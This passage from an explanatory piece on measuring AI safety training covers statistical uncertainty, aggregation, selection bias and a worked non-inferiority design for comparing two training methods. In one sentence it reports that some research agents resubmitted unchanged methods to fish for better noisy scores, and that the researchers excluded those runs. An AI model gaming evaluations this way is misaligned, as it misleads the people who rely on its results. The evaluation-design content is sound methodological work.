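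| Score before | Score after | Failures before and after | Share closed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 80% | 200 and 100 | 50% | 39% to 59% |
| 90% | 95% | 50 and 25 | 50% | 20% to 69% |
| 98% | 99% | 10 and 5 | 50% | −45% to 83% |

Rescaling the scores doesn't make up for having too few failures. The data in the last row are compatible with training that removes most failures and with training that makes them considerably more common. If the untrained model had happened to fail seven times instead of ten, the same trained model would have closed 29% of the gap.

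Chen and colleagues combined three to five benchmarks for each behavior with a geometric mean, which multiplies the shares and takes a root. This favors methods that improve the score on every benchmark. Shares of 80%, 80% and 1% give 19%, and a method that leaves any benchmark at or below its starting score gets zero. Chance variation on one nearly saturated benchmark could therefore determine the combined score. With the numbers in the last row of the table, a method that truly halves the failures would show no improvement about 12% of the time.

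The agents also tried about 150 methods for each behavior, and the researchers point out that choosing the method with the best of so many noisy scores exaggerates how good it is. If 150 equally good methods had scores with a standard deviation of 5 points, the highest score would be about 13 points too high on average. Some agents exploited the noise by resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a better score. The researchers excluded the 2.4% of runs in which they caught this or other cheating.

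A benchmark that the agents never saw gives better evidence. The top method beat the untrained model on it for all ten behaviors, which would happen about once in a thousand times if the methods had no effect. The evidence that the methods did not harm general ability is weaker, because a method failed that check only if its 95% interval on a capability benchmark lay entirely below the untrained model's interval. On a 500-question test where the untrained model scores 70%, a method could lower the measured score by about 8 points and still pass.

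### A plan for comparing two safety-training methods

Suppose a developer wants to switch from training method A to a cheaper method, B, and needs to know whether B is nearly as safe. Models trained by either method comply with about 1% of harmful requests in the developer's standard test.

In a pilot, the developer first trains four models with each method and gives them several thousand harder requests, such as disguised ones and long conversations in which the user keeps pushing. It keeps 2,000 requests of medium difficulty, on which the pilot models fail about 30% of the time on average. It pools the results from both methods when choosing the requests, to avoid building the test around one method's weaknesses. It then checks the average failure rate on new models, because some of the chosen requests will have looked harder in the pilot than they are.

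If B's true failure rate on these requests is 35% and A's is 30%, detecting the gap takes about 1,400 requests per model, before allowing for run-to-run variation. On the standard test, the same difference in log-odds would correspond to failure rates of 1.25% and 1.0%, and detecting it would take about 27,000 requests per model.

Next, the developer sets the margin in writing. A model without safety training fails on 70% of the chosen requests, and method A lowers that rate by 40 percentage points, to 30%. The developer decides that B must keep at least seven eighths of that reduction, or 35 points, so the margin is 5 points. As in a non-inferiority trial, the developer only needs to rule out that B's failure rate is 5 points higher than A's.

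The pilot suggests that models trained by the same method differ with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. Small pilots often underestimate this, so the developer plans for 2 points. It trains five new models with each method, using different seeds, and gives all ten the same 2,000 requests. If the paired results have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2^2 + 2^2}{5} + \frac{2{,}100}{2{,}000}} \approx 1.6 \text{ points}$$

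where 2,100 is the question-level variance in squared percentage points. With only five runs per method, the upper limit of a one-sided 95% interval is about 3 points above the measured difference. B therefore passes if it fails no more than about 2 points more often than A in the experiment. If the methods are equal, B has a nearly 90% chance of passing. If B is really 5 points worse, the chance is 5%.

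The developer also trains five control models with method A, but removes enough safety examples to make them about 8 points worse. It gives them the same requests and mixes their answers with those of the other models, so that the graders don't know which model wrote which answer. The experiment should detect a gap of this size almost every time. If it doesn't, the developer should find out what went wrong before drawing any conclusion about B. A control with no safety training would be less useful, because the gap would be 40 points, which even a crude test could detect.

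To look for failures that only B produces, the developer randomly samples 500 of the requests it did not choose. People read every answer that the graders flag and a sample of those the graders pass. The developer also runs a held-out evaluation unlike either method's training data, such as a set of agentic tasks. If B shows no new kind of failure on the 500 requests, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 0.6% on the rate of such failures for similar requests, provided the graders and readers miss few of them.

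The main comparison takes 15 training runs and 30,000 answers, on top of the pilot. Training three models per method instead of five would save money, but the standard error would rise to 1.9 points. The upper limit would then be about 4 points above the measured difference, so B could pass only if it came within about 1 point of A. Even if the two methods were equally safe, B would not pass about a third of the time.
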